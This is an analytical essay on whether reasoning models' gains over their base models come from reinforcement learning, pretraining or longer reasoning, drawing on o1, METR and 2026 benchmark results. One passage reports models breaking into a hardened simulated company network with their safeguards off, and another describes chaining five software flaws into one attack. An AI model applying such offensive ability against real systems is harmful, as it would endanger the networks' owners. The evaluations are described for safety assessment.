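Most of o1's gain over GPT-4 came from more than improved reliability. If o1's training had only made GPT-4's occasional successes reliable, giving GPT-4 eight attempts should have brought it much closer to o1, but about 90% of the gain remained, measured on a logarithmic scale. If every further eightfold increase in attempts narrowed the gap by the same amount, GPT-4 would need hundreds of millions of attempts to catch up.

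The same figures support the strong version more if o1 gets only one attempt. With eight attempts, GPT-4 could complete tasks almost five times as long as with one, and at that rate it would need about 15 attempts to match o1's single attempt. Both extrapolations are crude, and the ranking of models can depend on the number of attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a slightly later model from Anthropic, beat o1 when each had one attempt but did worse when each had eight.

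GPT-4 was also probably not o1's starting model. OpenAI puts GPT-4's log-perplexity at about 0.91, and Faisal puts o1's at about 0.90, so the two base models predicted text about equally well. But Mowshowitz notes a concern that these figures may not account for a change in how OpenAI split text into tokens after GPT-4. Chen and colleagues also showed that two models with equal loss can differ in how often they produce good solutions. Some of o1's advantage may have come from better data that OpenAI added before reinforcement learning.

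### How much came from thinking longer

The philosopher Toby Ord, who made the argument about one bit of information per attempt, also estimated how much of the early reasoning models' gains came from longer reasoning. In one comparison between a base model and a reasoning model, training improved accuracy somewhat at a fixed response length, but most of the gain came from responses about 30 times longer.

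Ord then used OpenAI's charts to compare the gains from using more computation to answer questions with the gains from using more for reinforcement learning. When o1 used 100 times as much computation to answer AIME problems, its accuracy rose from about 20% to 80%. When OpenAI used 100 times as much for reinforcement learning, accuracy rose from about 33% to 66%. Going from 20% to 80% by training alone would therefore take about 10,000 times as much computation. Results from o1's successor, o3, roughly confirmed this, with accuracy rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training computation. Generally, ten times as much reinforcement learning improves accuracy about as much as using three times as many tokens per answer.

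These estimates show where the extra computation goes, but not that the base model could already use it. A base model that writes 30 times as much may only repeat itself, and reinforcement learning taught o1 to make the extra tokens useful. As with the chained tries discussed earlier, whether this counts as a new capability depends on whether later steps build on earlier ones. GPT-4 could make about 30 separate attempts with the computation o1 uses for one such response, more than the 15 or so it might need to match o1. But someone would still have to pick out the successful attempt, while o1 gives a single answer.

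In October 2025, Ord concluded that cheap gains from reinforcement learning had nearly run out. The first reasoning models were trained with so little of it that OpenAI could increase it tenfold at almost no extra cost. By July 2025, xAI had apparently used as much computation for Grok 4's reinforcement learning as for its pretraining. Another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would then multiply the total cost of training by 5.5. A gain comparable to the one between GPT-3 and GPT-4 would require about a million times as much reinforcement learning.

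*metr time horizons now 10x year* made a similar forecast from METR's data, in which the length of task that models could complete was growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of computing costs.

### The record of 2026

Progress clearly sped up in 2026, at least on broad measures, but not by enough to count as a discontinuous jump. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and noted that reasoning models appeared at around the same time. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the rate at about 14 points a year. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and *The Epoch Brief* of November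 11, 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, a rise of 20 points in a year, or almost one and a half times the trend.

Scores on single benchmarks rose much more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive environments whose rules and goals the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

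GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100% in a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models, 30 points more than it scored without the adaptation. Some of the failures in March may therefore have come from the setup rather than missing skills. Developers also had little reason to work on this kind of task before March. Christiano's explanation of AlphaGo could apply here, that progress on a neglected problem can be fast once a well-funded team takes it on. To choose between these explanations, researchers would have to give the March models many attempts in the November setups and train one of those models on similar games.

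The change in hacking ability has more serious consequences. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both models took over the range, a simulated company network that models try to break into, in every completed run without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so. The institute had hardened the network and planted no way in, and both models did original security research to get through. However, the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

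A jump from never succeeding to always succeeding may exaggerate the underlying change. Ten failures in ten runs, for example, would still be compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. An attack also has to get several steps right in sequence, so its success rate can jump, as in the 20-step problem. In *What I learned this week*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explains an earlier jump by Anthropic's Claude Mythos the same way. Previous models could find individual flaws in software, while Mythos could combine five into one working attack. Patel attributes the apparent discontinuity to the need to combine flaws, not to a sudden rise in intelligence.

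This explanation fits the middle version well, but nobody has confirmed it for the cyber range. To confirm it, researchers would have to start GPT-5.6 Sol at each stage of the attack, with the earlier stages already complete, and measure how often it passed that stage. If it never passed one of the stages, the newer models must have gained a skill that it lacked.

Change has been smoother in everyday work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often its agents complete real research tasks unaided. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

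These figures also give a rough test of whether failures are independent. If they were, and a task twice as long were simply two shorter tasks in a row, agents would have completed about 5% of the longer tasks in March and 21% in October. They did considerably better, which suggests that failures cluster on particular tasks. Sudden rises on long tasks depend on many independent chances to fail, so this clustering may be one reason OpenAI's averages rose without a jump. The uneven results also differ from Soares's sharp left turn, in which abilities in many fields would rise together.

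### Where the gains arose

Much of the improvement in 2026 may have begun in pretraining. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the log-perplexities that OpenAI published for its models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

Small differences in log-perplexity add up over a long text. OpenAI reports a log-perplexity of about 0.76 for the model that began solving open mathematical problems, compared with 0.91 for GPT-4. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4 gave the correct next token a typical probability of 40% and the newer model gave it 47%. Over 100 tokens, this makes the newer model about 3 million times as likely to produce the correct text. OpenAI measured this on its own code, and the improvement may differ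 for solutions to hard problems. Still, it shows how better pretraining could let reinforcement learning find solutions it would otherwise never have found.

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to AI that helps with the research. In its post, the company says the mathematical results came suddenly, one after another, once it moved to the 0.76 model. Mowshowitz replies that this does not show that lower perplexity caused the jump, because many other things were improving at the same time. OpenAI expects more new capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70.

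The acceleration might also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz reports that Ord has this concern but doubts that it is right, while noting that OpenAI used a small set of test data. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on the same data with the same tokenizer, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. This gives some reassurance about the measurements, because a second company has reached a similar level, but it does not confirm the more recent and steeper part of OpenAI's curve.

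Anthropic's Kaplan objects that loss misses much of a model's capability, based partly on the company's own models. Faisal reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a minimum for a model's capabilities but no maximum. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives another example of progress after pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, a model many people had found disappointing.

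If two models have equal pretraining loss, one model's gain over the other came after pretraining, but reinforcement learning may not have produced all of it. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel points out that companies pay large numbers of experts, such as lawyers and consultants, to demonstrate their work so that models have some chance of earning a reward in those fields. If a model imitates these demonstrations before practising the same tasks, supervised training may have supplied the new skill. This would fit the prerequisite view, but comparing pretraining losses would not reveal it.

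The Chinese news site ifeng reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic's newest model, an unreleased one from November 2026, had a much lower pretraining loss than its predecessors and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's loss also broke sharply from its earlier trend, but its scores on two capability indexes did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). To explain this gap, METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so a better base model might bring a smaller gain than expected if its training did less to extend its reasoning.

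Researchers also disagree about why Anthropic's models began to improve faster. METR spent about eleven weeks at the company studying how much AI speeds up its research. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval of 1.3 to 3 times). METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the increase.

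The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers a simpler explanation, that each company accelerated once and Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. The acceleration of 2024 came almost entirely from OpenAI's models, and progress in Anthropic's models accelerated by a similar factor only in late 2025. On this account, the second acceleration is a one-time gain and should fade, while METR's explanation allows it to continue or grow. Neither explanation fits easily with the idea that more computation drives progress. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that most Claude models of 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations in training and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms.

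The forecasts of a slowdown assumed that pretraining would not speed up again. Ord's estimates of how reinforcement learning scales could still be right, since OpenAI's base models improved for reasons other than reinforcement learning. The sudden gains don't refute the strong version either, because the companies kept replacing the starting model.

### What outsiders can test

Yue and colleagues could compare models before and after training because the models were public. Outsiders have to guess even which of the systems behind the gains of 2026 share a base model. In *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs*, sshh gave models multiple-choice questions about the events of particular days and looked for the date after which they began to fail. The results suggest that Anthropic's models from Claude Opus 4.7 onward share a pretraining run that ended in late December 2025, and that GPT-5.6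 has a different base model from GPT-5.5. If so, the differences among those Claude models arose later in training. But two separate runs could use data with the same end date, so a shared cutoff is only weak evidence of a shared base model.

METR has seen much better evidence. According to its summary, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, Anthropic gave METR staff internal data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the computation spent on each. Anthropic then removed from the public report much of the evidence that METR considered most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

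The mathematical results of 2026 are the most impressive gains and among the hardest to explain. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, and that Anthropic later used Claude to cut the formal proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. These results are strong evidence of what the finished system can do, but they don't show which stage of training made them possible. OpenAI gives the log-perplexity of the base model behind its own results, but not how much reinforcement learning followed or what kind. Google DeepMind, by contrast, described AlphaProof's training in enough detail to show what each stage contributed.

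Sampling the base model many times would be a poor test for these proofs, because the model would almost certainly never write a complete proof of the Riemann hypothesis, whichever version of the prerequisite view is right. A better test would break the proof into lemmas and measure how often the base model could prove each one, given those before it. This still wouldn't test whether the base model could choose the lemmas, which may have been the hardest part.

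The table sorts the main cases by how well the prerequisite view accounts for them:

| Gain | Status | Test that would help most |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero on AIME 2024 | Explained, probably even by the strong version | 1,024 attempts per problem by DeepSeek-V3-Base, with the reasoning checked |
| GPT-4 to o1 on METR's tasks | Partly explained; the middle version fits better than the strong one | o1 against its own base model, with equal numbers of tokens |
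| ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 | Unexplained | The March models in the November setups |
| The UK cyber range | Unexplained, with a plausible account from chained steps | GPT-5.6 Sol at each stage of the attack |
| The mathematical proofs | Untestable from outside | The base model on each lemma, and a record of its later training |

Anyone with enough computing power can run the first of these tests. The others require cooperation from the companies, or from evaluators who still have access to the older models.
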